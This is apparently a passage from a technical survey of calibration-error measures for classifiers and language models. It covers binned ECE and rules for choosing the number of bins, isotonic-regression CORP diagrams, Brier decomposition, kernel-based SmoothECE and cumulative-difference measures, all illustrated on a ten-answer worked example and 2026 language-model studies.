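On the ten answers, two bins have accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, which passes because accuracy doesn't fall from one bin to the next. Ten answers don't divide evenly into three bins, so the software has to round. If it puts leftover answers in the first bins, the bins hold four, three and three answers, with accuracies of 0.5, 0.67 and 1. If it rounds each bin edge down, they hold three, three and four, with accuracies of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.75. Both versions pass. With four bins, accuracy falls to 0.5 in the third bin under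 either way of rounding, so the method uses three bins. The binned ECE is 0.099 if the first bin holds four answers and 0.109 if the last bin does.

Roelofs and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect accuracy to rise with a model's score. Their argument uses the ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers scoring above a threshold against the share of wrong answers scoring above it, for every threshold. With unlimited data, a model trained to maximise likelihood should have an ROC curve that bends only one way, which happens exactly when accuracy never falls as the score rises. Recalibration methods commonly assume this too.

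ECE-sweep limits the noise but doesn't subtract it. It works less well for perfectly calibrated models because it tends to choose more than four bins, when four or fewer would be best.

### The cube-root rule

A simpler approach sets the number of bins from the sample size alone. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, prove that with B equal-width bins, the average distance between the binned ECE and the true calibration error is at most

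$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}}$$

L is the fastest rate at which the true frequency of right answers changes with the score. For a perfectly calibrated model it is 1, because the frequency rises as fast as the score. The first term accounts for cancellation and the second for noise, as in the rough guide given earlier. Their sum is smallest when B is about the cube root of 2.9(1 + L)²n. Equal-mass bins have a more complicated formula with the same growth rate.

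Four assumptions support this result.

- The answers are independent of one another.
- The scores have a continuous distribution, so no exact value keeps coming up.
- The true frequency has no sudden jumps, which is what a finite L means.
- Each answer has one score and one yes-or-no outcome, and the evaluator uses the absolute error.

The formula is a better guide to how the number of bins should grow with the number of answers than to the number itself. With 1,000 answers it gives 23 bins if L is 1 and 42 if L is 4, and the evaluator doesn't know L. Even with 23 bins, the formula only guarantees that the binned ECE is within 0.27 of the true error on average. With a million answers and 226 bins, the guarantee is 0.027. The actual gap is probably much smaller in both cases, because the proof covers the worst case. Dimitriadis and colleagues derive the same cube-root growth by minimising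 the error of the points in a reliability diagram with equal-mass bins.

At this rate, halving the guaranteed error takes eight times as many answers. Futami and Fujisawa show that a smoother relation between score and accuracy would not improve the rate, because binning treats all answers in a bin alike, however gradually accuracy changes across it. They call this a fundamental limitation of binning.

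*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) uses another rule for the number of bins, the Sturges rule, which adds one to the base-2 logarithm of the sample size and rounds up. This gives 11 bins for 1,000 answers and only 21 for a million.

### Letting isotonic regression choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues remove the need to choose bins. In their example of rain forecasts for 92 days in Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 or 11 equal-width bins gives drastically different reliability diagrams. Their alternative, CORP, uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm fits this curve as a series of flat steps, each of which serves as a bin.

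1. Sort the answers by score and start with one block for each distinct score, so that answers with the same score stay together.
2. If a block has a higher share of right answers than the next block, merge the two and compute their joint share.
3. Repeat until the shares never fall from one block to the next.

The outcomes of the ten answers, in order of score, are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The first answer is correct and the second is wrong, so they merge into a block with a frequency of 0.5. The third and fourth answers merge in the same way, and the two pairs form one step because their frequencies are equal. The sixth and seventh answers also merge to 0.5, which is lower than the fifth answer's frequency of 1, so the fifth joins them and the frequency becomes 0.67. The last three answers are all correct.

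| Answers | Average score | Frequency | Difference | Share of answers | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.605 | 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.4 | 0.042 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.783 | 0.67 | 0.117 | 0.3 | 0.035 |
| 8 to 10 | 0.927 | 1.00 | 0.073 | 0.3 | 0.022 |

The binned error on these blocks is 0.099. Three rising steps replace the zigzag in the ten-bin diagram. They show overconfidence at scores up to 0.83 and underconfidence at scores of 0.88 and above.

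There are no settings to choose, so two evaluators with the same answers get the same diagram. Among recalibrations that preserve the order of the scores, the steps achieve the best possible Brier score on those answers. The same holds for every other proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which a forecaster does best by reporting honest probabilities. With enough data, the steps approach the true frequencies, as long as those frequencies never fall as the score rises.

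Dimitriadis and colleagues draw a consistency band around the diagonal to show how far the fitted frequencies could stray from it by chance. The evaluator keeps the scores, draws each outcome at random with the score as its probability, and reruns the algorithm. After many repetitions, the middle 90 percent of the fitted values at each score form the band. For the ten answers, the band at the lowest score runs from 0 to about 0.9, so the fitted frequency of 0.5 there is not evidence of miscalibration. For a confidence band, which shows the uncertainty around the steps, the evaluator draws the outcomes using the fitted frequencies as probabilities instead. Both bands assume that the answers are independent, which may not hold for questions about the same passage.

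### Splitting the Brier score

CORP also measures miscalibration with a single number. It computes three components from the Brier scores of three sets of forecasts: the original scores, the recalibrated scores from the isotonic steps, and a constant forecast equal to the overall share of right answers.

- Miscalibration is the original Brier score minus the recalibrated one, or how much recalibration helps.
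- Discrimination is the constant forecast's Brier score minus the recalibrated one, or how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.
- Uncertainty is the constant forecast's Brier score, which depends only on how often the answers are right.

The original Brier score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. The table gives the components for the ten answers and for two of the Niamey forecasts.

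| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten answers | 0.200 | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.210 |
| Rain, European weather centre | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Rain, statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The European centre's forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 a constant forecast would have had. The decomposition shows that miscalibration raised the score by more than the forecast's useful information lowered it. With ideal recalibration, the score would have been 0.200.

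*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares many models by plotting discrimination against miscalibration, with one point per model. Lines connect points with equal Brier scores, so a reader can see whether a model scores badly because its probabilities are miscalibrated or because they are uninformative.

Binned ECE has the advantage of being in units of probability, unlike the miscalibration component. Taking the component's square root doesn't solve this. For the ten answers, the square root is 0.18, but the root-mean-square distance between the scores and the fitted steps is 0.11. The square root is larger because the component also includes the benefit of flattening scores that were in the wrong order within a block. The two values would be equal with unlimited data and a true frequency that never falls as the score rises.

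### Binned ECE as a fit to the test data

Isotonic regression on the test set is a form of recalibration, and evaluators normally avoid fitting anything to test data. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* proves that ordinary binned ECE also amounts to recalibrating on the test set. Suppose an evaluator adds one constant to all the scores in each bin, choosing the constants to minimise the squared error against the outcomes. The best constant for each bin is its accuracy minus its average score, so the average distance between the old and new scores is exactly the binned ECE. In the worked example, the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.5 and an average score of 0.855, so recalibration moves its scores of 0.83 and 0.88 down to 0.475 and 0.525.

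Estimating calibration error can be viewed as fitting a recalibration map to the test answers and then measuring how far the map moves the scores. Any recalibration method can supply the map. A flexible method may fit noise, and a restrictive one may miss the true shape. Binned ECE can do both because its map can jump at bin edges but must run parallel to the diagonal within each bin.

Cross-validation can then choose the number of bins. The evaluator divides the test answers into several parts, uses all but one part to fit a constant for each bin, and measures the squared error on the part left out. After repeating this for each part and each number of bins, the evaluator chooses the number with the lowest error, preferring fewer bins when the errors differ by less than 0.1 percent. The evaluator still computes the binned ECE on the full test set, so cross-validation avoids using too many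 bins but leaves some noise in the estimate.

### Objections

Critics can reply that someone still has to choose the rule that sets the bins. On the ten answers, the estimates of expected calibration error differ by a factor of three depending on the rule.

| Rule | Bins | Binned ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Cube root of n, rounded down | 2 | 0.055 |
| ECE-sweep | 3 | 0.099 or 0.109 |
| Isotonic regression | 3 | 0.099 |
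| Sturges rule | 5 | 0.171 |

Choosing a binning rule before seeing the results prevents an evaluator from picking the bins that favour a model, and it makes the measured calibration error reproducible. But errors measured with different rules still aren't comparable, and ten answers are too few for any rule to work well. CORP best avoids the problem of choosing bins because it has no setting to tune, though its users still choose a scoring rule and assume that accuracy rises with the confidence score.

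Isotonic regression assumes that accuracy never falls as the score rises, and that assumption can fail. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.52 to 550 answers, all correct, and a score of 0.58 to 450 answers, all wrong. Isotonic regression merges everything into one block with an average score of 0.547 and an accuracy of 0.55. The binned error is 0.003, while the true calibration error is 0.525. Dimitriadis and colleagues respond that falling frequencies are counterintuitive and that practitioners routinely dismiss them as artefacts. This is reasonable for an ordinary classifier but less convincing for language models, because the likelihood argument doesn't cover verbalized confidence or scores that measure agreement between repeated answers. An evaluator can check for a reversal this large with a plain reliability diagram that uses a few bins.

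Overfitting is harder to dismiss. The algorithm chooses its blocks after seeing the outcomes, so even a perfectly calibrated model almost always has some measured miscalibration. With the scores of the ten answers, such a model would have an average miscalibration component of about 0.07, about twice the 0.034 in the example. To account for this, the evaluator can compare the measured component with the values a calibrated model would have, which come from the same simulation that produces the consistency band.

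### Use in language-model research in 2026

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its calibration measurements on 30 open-weight models. Its datasets range from 421 general-knowledge questions to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of factual subjects, so one fixed number of bins would suit them poorly. The paper finds that training models to follow instructions makes calibration significantly worse. However, ECE-sweep can choose different numbers of bins for a model before and after this training, which is a drawback when comparing the two.

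Sahoo uses equal-mass bins to test whether training that rewards a model for agreeing with wrong answers harms its calibration. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the binned ECE was 0.097 for the original model and 0.103 after this training. The 95 percent interval for the original model ran from 0.075 to 0.126, and Sahoo reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

Subtracting noise would matter more for Sahoo's second result. After recalibration, the error on 800 test questions was 0.042 for the model trained to agree and 0.037 for a control model trained on correct answers. Sahoo interprets the gap as a lasting effect of the reward. The Sturges rule gives 11 bins for 800 answers. With that many bins, and S(1 − S) averaging between 0.15 and 0.20, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected error of about 0.04. Both errors are therefore close to what noise alone would produce,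 and the gap between them is weak evidence of any remaining miscalibration.

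## The case for smoothing with kernels

Choosing a better number of bins doesn't remove their edges. In the worked example, raising one score from 0.78 to 0.81 puts a right answer in the next of the ten bins, and the binned ECE falls from 0.171 to 0.130. Kernel smoothing has no edges. It estimates the frequency of right answers at a score t as a weighted average of all the outcomes, with weights that fade as the distance from t grows:

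$$\text{smoothed frequency at } t = \frac{\sum_i K_\sigma(t, S_i)\,Y_i}{\sum_i K_\sigma(t, S_i)}$$

The kernel K gives each answer a weight that shrinks as its score gets farther from t, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weight shrinks. With the usual kernel, a normal curve, an answer one bandwidth from t has 61 percent of the full weight, and an answer two bandwidths away has 14 percent. A small change in a score changes its weight only slightly, so the estimate cannot jump.

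The bandwidth plays the same role as bin width. In the worked example, a bandwidth of 0.01 gives a smoothed frequency of 0.92 at a score of 0.80, because nearly all the weight is on the correct answer scored 0.78. A bandwidth of 0.05 spreads the weight over more answers and gives 0.65. A very large bandwidth gives the overall accuracy, 0.70. As with bins, a narrow bandwidth leaves too much noise, and a wide one lets overconfidence and underconfidence cancel.

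### Why the true calibration error can jump

The true calibration error, which uses no bins, can also change abruptly, even with unlimited data. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common kinds of question. The model always gets the first kind wrong and the second kind right. If it gives every answer a score of 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated.

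Suppose the scores change to 0.499 for the first kind and 0.501 for the second. Every answer with the lower score is wrong and every answer with the higher score is right. The calibration gaps are −0.499 and +0.499, so the true calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.499, even though anyone who reads the scores as probabilities would still treat them almost exactly like 0.5. Binned ECE has the same problem. An even number of equal-width bins has an edge at 0.5 and gives 0.499, while an odd number puts all the answers in one bin and gives 0.

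Błasiok and colleagues propose a different quantity, the distance from calibration. It is the smallest average change in the scores that would make the model perfectly calibrated:

$$\min_{G \text{ calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|S - G|$$

G stands for the scores of any perfectly calibrated model on the same questions. In the example, the distance is 0.001 because moving every score back to 0.5 is enough to make the model perfectly calibrated.

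A model's distance from calibration is never larger than its true calibration error, because replacing each score with the true frequency at that score makes the model calibrated, and the average change in score is exactly that error. A model with a low calibration error is therefore close to calibration, but one with a high error may be close too.

An evaluator who has only scores and outcomes cannot compute the distance exactly, because it also depends on which questions received which scores. Błasiok and colleagues construct two cases with identical scores and outcomes in which the distance is on the order of a small number α in one and α² in the other. They prove that no measure based only on scores and outcomes can determine the distance more precisely than this. They therefore ask for a weaker property, which they call consistency. A measure is consistent if it lies between two bounds,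 each a constant times some power of the distance.

Binned ECE fails this test, but they suggest repairing it by adding the width of the widest bin to the binned error. The sum is an upper limit on the distance, apart from sampling noise. With ten equal-width bins and a binned error of 0.05, the distance is at most 0.15.

### SmoothECE

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) uses kernel smoothing to build a consistent calibration measure. Its four-step algorithm doesn't require the evaluator to choose a bandwidth.

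1. Subtract the score from the outcome for each answer.
2. Choose a trial bandwidth σ and spread each difference over the score range as a normal curve with standard deviation σ, centred on the answer's score. Fold any part of the curve beyond 0 or 1 back inside the range, like a reflection in a mirror.
3. Add up the curves and divide by the number of answers, n. Measure the area between the result and zero, counting area below zero as positive.
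4. Try other bandwidths until the area equals the bandwidth. That common value is SmoothECE.

In symbols, the area in the third step is

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} K_\sigma(t, S_i)\,(Y_i - S_i)\Big|\,dt$$

This resembles the formula for binned ECE, but with overlapping curves instead of separate bins. Positive and negative differences cancel where their curves overlap. Widening the curves never increases the area, so exactly one bandwidth equals the area it produces, and binary search can find it.

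For the ten answers, a bandwidth of 0.08 gives an area of 0.083. A slightly larger bandwidth makes the two equal at about 0.082. Raising the score of 0.78 to 0.81, which lowered the binned ECE by 0.041, changes SmoothECE by less than 0.005.

The mirror in the second step matters because many models give scores close to 1. An ordinary normal curve centred on 1 would have half its weight above 1, where no scores exist. Błasiok and Nakkiran point out that even when scores are spread uniformly, an ordinary normal kernel roughly halves the estimated density near the boundaries.

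Setting the bandwidth equal to the error means that the method smooths badly calibrated models heavily and well-calibrated ones lightly. With too little smoothing, the jumps return. With too much, real miscalibration disappears. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that their rule avoids both problems. If d is the distance from calibration, in a version that depends only on scores and outcomes, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d \;\le\; \text{SmoothECE} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}$$

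These limits are loose. A SmoothECE of 0.05 is compatible with any distance from about 0.0006 to 0.1. In the example with scores of 0.499 and 0.501, SmoothECE is about 0.02, twenty times the distance but far below the true calibration error of 0.499.

Błasiok and Nakkiran also show the difference on simulated data. They start with a nearly calibrated sample, then raise the scores of right answers and lower those of wrong answers, each by at most 0.05. The binned ECE with 20 bins rises from 0.06 to 0.31, while SmoothECE stays nearly constant.

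SmoothECE still has a noise floor. For scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the same normal approximation used for bins gives a floor of about the cube root of 0.014/n for n answers. This is 0.05 for 100 answers, 0.03 for 500 and 0.011 for 10,000, compared with about 0.10, 0.046 and 0.010 for ten equal-mass bins. SmoothECE has the lower floor on small samples because noise widens the bandwidth, but this advantage disappears on large samples because the bandwidth keeps shrinking. For the ten answers, the floor is roughly 0.1, higher than their SmoothECE of 0.082.

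### The matching diagram

The smoothed reliability diagram plots the smoothed frequency of correct answers against the score, using the same bandwidth as SmoothECE. In Błasiok and Nakkiran's software, the thickness of the line shows how many scores lie nearby, and a shaded band shows the uncertainty.

The diagram smooths the outcomes, but SmoothECE smooths the differences between outcome and score. Consider a model that always gives a score of 0.5 and is right half the time. Its smoothed outcomes are 0.5 everywhere, so the diagram's line is off the diagonal at scores near 0.5. The average distance from the diagonal is about 0.8 times the bandwidth, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. The model's smoothed differences are zero. The diagram still uses outcomes because adding smoothed differences back to the score could produce frequencies below 0 or above 1.

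Readers can therefore only roughly estimate SmoothECE from the diagram. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that the average distance from the diagonal is within 0.8 bandwidths of SmoothECE. If SmoothECE is 0.05, that average distance could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.09.

### Other kernel measures

Some researchers use kernels to estimate the true calibration error. Zhang and colleagues proposed such an estimator in 2020, and Popordanoska and colleagues proposed another in 2022. One method estimates how densely the scores of right answers and of wrong answers lie around each point. Dividing the density of right answers by the total density gives the frequency of right answers at that score, and the estimator averages the distance between this frequency and the score.

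Density-based estimation uses smoothing only to deal with limited data, and the bandwidth should shrink towards zero as the sample grows. A density-based estimate that works well therefore approaches the true calibration error, including its jumps. SmoothECE keeps a positive bandwidth for any miscalibrated model, even with unlimited data, because smoothing is part of its definition. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, one density-based estimator was more biased than binned ECE, though Lane suggests that its default settings may be the cause.

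Kernel calibration errors are a different quantity. The true calibration error is the largest possible average of weight × (outcome − score), where each score is given a weight between −1 and 1. The average is largest when the weight is 1 wherever the model is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident. A function that assigns these weights is called a test function, and it can flip between 1 and −1 for two nearly identical scores. Kernel calibration errors prevent this by allowing only test functions that change gradually with the score.

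In 2018, Aviral Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain used a kernel to define which test functions count as gradual. The maximum then has a simple formula, which Błasiok and colleagues give as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(Y_i - S_i)(Y_j - S_j)\,K(S_i, S_j)}$$

The sum runs over all pairs of answers. A pair adds to the error if both outcomes are above their scores or both are below, and reduces it otherwise. The kernel gives more weight to pairs with similar scores. Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain wanted a penalty that could improve a network's calibration during training, which binned ECE cannot easily provide. In 2019, Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah extended the approach to whole sets of class probabilities and used it to test statistically whether a model is calibrated.

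The choice of kernel affects whether the measure is consistent, as well as how much it smooths. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the measure is consistent with the Laplace kernel, which falls off exponentially with the distance between two scores. It isn't consistent with a Gaussian kernel, because the error can then be vanishingly small for a model that isn't close to calibration.

The size of a kernel calibration error also depends on the scale of the kernel. With the kernel e<sup>−|u−v|</sup> for scores u and v, the error for the ten answers is 0.063, but this doesn't mean that confidence and accuracy differ by 6 percentage points. Doubling the kernel would multiply the error by 1.4, even if the model stayed the same.

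### Bandwidths, boundaries and sharp gaps

Density-based estimators replace the choice of bins with a choice of bandwidth, as Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) note in *How Flawed Is ECE?*. SmoothECE's rule sets the bandwidth, but evaluators can still choose how to measure the distance between scores. Błasiok and Nakkiran also define a version based on log-odds, in which 0.98 and 0.99 are much farther apart than 0.50 and 0.51. The two versions give different values, so evaluators should state which one they used.

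Reflection solves only part of the problem near 1. Scores near 1 lie below it, so the smoothed frequency in the diagram is too low there. For a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread scores and a bandwidth of 0.05, the line reaches only about 0.96 at a score of 1, which looks like overconfidence. SmoothECE avoids this by smoothing the differences between outcomes and scores. But if nearly all the scores lie between 0.95 and 1, a bandwidth of 0.05 averages most of them together, so SmoothECE is close to the overall difference between confidence and accuracy.

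Smoothing can also hide large gaps between scores and accuracy. In Nixon and colleagues' example, where every answer at 0.52 is wrong and every answer at 0.58 is right, SmoothECE is only about 0.105, against a true calibration error of 0.465. Błasiok and Nakkiran regard this as intended. Moving every score by 0.03, to 0.55, would make the model calibrated, so by their definition the model is already close to calibrated. SmoothECE would still mislead an evaluator who wants to know how often the model is right when it gives a score of 0.58. For models that use only a few distinct scores, Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend a separate bin for each score.

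Chidambaram and colleagues question whether the jumps matter in practice. They prove that when the set of possible inputs is finite, the true calibration error can jump only if the model gives the same score to at least two of them. They also tested a smoothed error that adds random noise to a network's raw output before computing the probability. On three standard image datasets, the smoothed error was nearly identical to binned ECE for a range of models. They conclude that published binned errors may not be particularly fragile.

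The experiments support binned ECE better than the theorem does. If every question has its own score, the true calibration error no longer jumps, but it compares each score with the true frequency for a single question. A model that is always right on 80 percent of questions and always wrong on the rest, with a different score close to 0.8 for each question, would have an error of about 0.32. Binned ECE avoids this by pooling nearby scores, so in such cases it already measures a smoothed error. The theorem also does not rule out jumps when a language model outputs the same round confidence for many different questions.

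### SmoothECE and binned ECE for language models

In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report SmoothECE alongside six versions of binned ECE. They recalibrate instruction-trained language models by comparing them with their better-calibrated base models, without using the correct answers. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 multiple-choice questions. DACA is an earlier method that fits a temperature on questions where the base and instruction-trained models agree.

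| Scores | 10 equal-width bins | 15 equal-width bins | 10 equal-mass bins | SmoothECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1269 | 0.1269 | 0.1269 | 0.1510 |
| DACA | 0.0985 | 0.0985 | 0.0987 | 0.0870 |
| Kong and colleagues' method | 0.0348 | 0.0643 | 0.0693 | 0.0405 |

All the measures rank the three in the same order. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the new method also has a lower SmoothECE than the original scores. When two methods have similar scores, their order can depend on the measure. For the same model on the larger MMLU benchmark, ordinary temperature scaling has a lower ECE than the new method with ten equal-width bins (0.0483 versus 0.0499) but a higher SmoothECE (0.0486 versus 0.0475).

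In the last row of the table, going from 10 to 15 equal-width bins nearly doubles the error. SmoothECE has the advantage of not requiring a number of bins. Its drawback is that smoothing can hide error. Only noise can push binned error above the true calibration error, and noise would account for only about 0.01 here, so the equal-mass figure of 0.0693 suggests a true error of around 0.06 or more. SmoothECE is lower because its bandwidth of 0.04 lets opposite gaps at nearby scores cancel.

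In the first row, the binned error is the same for every set of bins, which happens when the model is overconfident in all of them. The smoothed differences should then be negative almost everywhere, and SmoothECE should also be about 0.127. But the published value is 0.1510, and SmoothECE is higher than the ten-bin error for the original scores in eight of the nine combinations. The definition doesn't explain these higher values. They may come from how the software handles scores very close to 1.

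Readers cannot convert SmoothECE values into binned ECE values or the reverse, and papers don't always label clearly which one they used. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) reports SmoothECE values as ECE. In *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026), a study of image classifiers, SmoothECE and equal-width ECE rank several recalibration methods differently, and the paper bases its conclusions on proper scoring rules instead. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, keeps ten-bin ECE and adds smoothed reliability diagrams in an appendix. Readers can compare its ECE figures with other ten-bin results and use the diagrams to check the shape of the miscalibration without bin edges.

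## The case for cumulative measures

Kernel smoothing replaces the choice of bins with a choice of bandwidth. Cumulative measures use an old idea from statistics to avoid both choices. A histogram of people's heights changes with the width of its bars, but the distribution function, which gives the share of people at or below each height, has no bars. A reliability diagram is like the histogram because it averages outcomes within bins. The cumulative difference plot, like the distribution function, adds up individual data points in order. It sums the differences between outcome and score, one answer at a time, from the lowest score to the highest.

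### Building the plot

Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, sorts the answers from the lowest score to the highest and keeps a running sum of outcome minus score. After k of the n answers, the height of the plot is

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(Y_i - S_i), \qquad C_0 = 0$$

and its horizontal position is k/n, the share of answers counted so far. A right answer with a score of 0.9 raises the plot by 0.1/n, and a wrong one lowers it by 0.9/n. The ten answers from the worked example give these heights:

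| Answers counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest score | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Outcome minus score | +0.48 | −0.58 | +0.37 | −0.69 | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.83 | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| Height | 0.048 | −0.010 | 0.027 | −0.042 | −0.016 | 0.006 | −0.077 | −0.065 | −0.058 | −0.055 |

The slope of the plot estimates the calibration gap. Between any two points, the rise is the sum of the differences divided by n, and the horizontal distance is the number of answers divided by n, so the slope is the accuracy minus the average score on those answers. A falling stretch indicates overconfidence, a rising one underconfidence, and a flat one good calibration. Over the second through seventh answers, the plot falls by 0.125 across 0.6 of its width, a slope of −0.21, which matches their accuracy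 of 0.5 minus their average score of 0.71.

The plot's height at a given score does not by itself show how the model did on the answers there, because it also includes all the answers with lower scores. After the ninth answer, the plot is at −0.058 but rising, because the last three answers are all correct. A model can be perfectly calibrated at scores near 0.95 and still have a plot far below zero there.

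Binned ECE can be computed from the same plot by reading the height at each bin edge and adding up the absolute changes from one edge to the next. With ten equal-width bins, the heights are 0, −0.010, −0.042, 0.006, −0.065 and −0.055, and the changes add up to 0.171, as before. With twenty bins, the height is read after every answer, so the total includes every zigzag and rises to 0.365, though most of the zigzags are due to chance. Cumulative measures use only the plot's extreme points, so small zigzags hardly affect them.

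### The maximum and the range

The cumulative maximum is the plot's largest distance from zero, in either direction. The cumulative range is the highest point minus the lowest, counting the starting zero. For the ten answers, the maximum is 0.077, reached after the seventh answer, and the range is 0.048 + 0.077 = 0.125. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues call these measures ECCE-MAD and ECCE-R, where ECCE stands for estimated (or empirical) cumulative calibration error. They are also known as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Kuiper calibration errors, after the statisticians who devised similar measures for comparing probability distributions.

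The range is the largest net error, ignoring sign, over any interval of scores, divided by n. For any unbroken run of answers in the sorted list, the net error divided by n is the height at the run's end minus the height just before it begins. The largest such difference, ignoring sign, is the highest point minus the lowest. For the ten answers, that interval runs from 0.58 to 0.83, where the model is overconfident by about 21 percentage points on 60 percent of the answers, which gives a range of 0.125. The range must include the starting zero because otherwise no interval could begin with the first answer.

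The range also doesn't depend on where the sum starts, as Tygert (2021) points out in *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population*. Starting elsewhere shifts the whole plot up or down, which leaves the distance between its extremes unchanged but can change the maximum distance from zero. For example, sorting the ten answers from the highest score to the lowest raises the maximum from 0.077 to 0.103, while the range stays at 0.125. Kuiper devised his statistic for points on a circle, which has no natural starting point.

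Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020) introduced the cumulative maximum as a measure of calibration in *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines*, at about the time Tygert proposed the plot. They prove that, with unlimited data, it equals the true calibration error when a model is overconfident at every score or underconfident at every score. In either case, the plot moves in only one direction and ends at its farthest point. For example, OpenAI's o1 on Humanity's Last Exam would have a cumulative maximum of about 0.85, the same as its binned ECE. When a model is overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others, both cumulative measures are smaller than the true calibration error.

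Gupta and colleagues also used a cumulative curve to recalibrate models. They plotted the running sum of outcomes alone against the share of answers counted, so that the slope is the frequency of correct answers at each score. They fitted a smooth curve, a cubic spline, to this running sum on one set of images and used its slope as the recalibration map on another. Before recalibration, the cumulative maximum of 13 image classifiers ranged from 0.9 to 21 percent. Afterwards, it was below 1 percent for 12 of the classifiers, and lower than with temperature scaling for nine of the 13.

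### How far the plot moves by chance

When a model is perfectly calibrated, outcome minus score averages zero for every answer. The plot is then a random walk, with no tendency to rise or fall. Its end point has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i(1-S_i)}$$

which is 0.128 for the ten answers. This is the natural unit for judging how far the plot has moved.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues use this unit to calculate what chance alone would produce. As the number of answers grows, the plot divided by this standard deviation approaches Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The largest distance from zero then averages √(π/2), or about 1.25 standard deviations, and the range averages 2√(2/π), or about 1.60. The result assumes that the answers are independent, that no two have the same score, and that no single answer accounts for much of the total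 variance.

The ten answers have a maximum of 0.60 standard deviations and a range of 0.97. The average range for ten answers is below 1.60, because a short walk has fewer steps in which to reach an extreme, but it is above 0.97. These results are therefore no evidence of miscalibration, in agreement with the comparison of the binned ECE with its noise floor.

A P-value makes the comparison more precise. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated model would have a measure at least as large as the one observed. Tygert (2022), in *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation*, gives formulas for both measures. If x is the range in standard deviations,

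$$P = 1 - 8\sum_{m\,=\,1,3,5,\ldots}\Big(\frac{1}{m^2\pi^2}+\frac{1}{x^2}\Big)\exp\Big(-\frac{m^2\pi^2}{2x^2}\Big)$$

where m runs over the odd numbers. The first term of the sum is accurate enough for most purposes when x is below 2.5. For the ten answers it gives a P-value of about 0.95. Chance alone produces a range above about 2.5 standard deviations, or a maximum above about 2.24, in 5 percent of large samples.

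These formulas are exact only in the limit of many answers. Tygert checked them at three sample sizes, each with 100,000 data sets simulated from perfectly calibrated models. With 100 answers, the P-values were too high on average, so the test raised fewer false alarms than intended but was also less likely to detect real miscalibration. Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, suggest relying on the formulas only when the sum of S(1 − S) over all answers is at least 30. That takes about 200 answers if S(1 − S) averages 0.15. The sum for the ten answers is 1.65, so their P-value of 0.95 is only a rough guide. When the sum is below 30, an evaluator can simulate outcomes from the scores many times and count how often the simulated plots move at least as far as the real one.

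Tygert warns that random walks often seem to drift for short stretches and advises trusting only long, steep slopes. As a guide, Tygert's plots include a triangle at the origin whose height above zero is one standard deviation of the end point. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues draw a larger triangle, four standard deviations tall from top to bottom, so readers need to check which scale a plot uses.

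### What more data does

For a perfectly calibrated model, the standard deviation of the end point is at most 1/(2√n) with n answers, so the cumulative maximum and range shrink towards zero as answers accumulate. For a miscalibrated model, they approach positive values, and the range approaches the largest net error over any interval of scores in the whole population. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove both results.

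They also prove that binned error can fail to separate calibrated models from miscalibrated ones. If the bins get narrower as the sample grows, but the number of answers in each bin stays below some limit, the noise never averages out. Even a perfectly calibrated model's expected error then stays above some fixed positive number. With 16 answers in each bin and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the binned ECE of a calibrated model stays near 0.08, whether the sample holds a thousand answers or a million.

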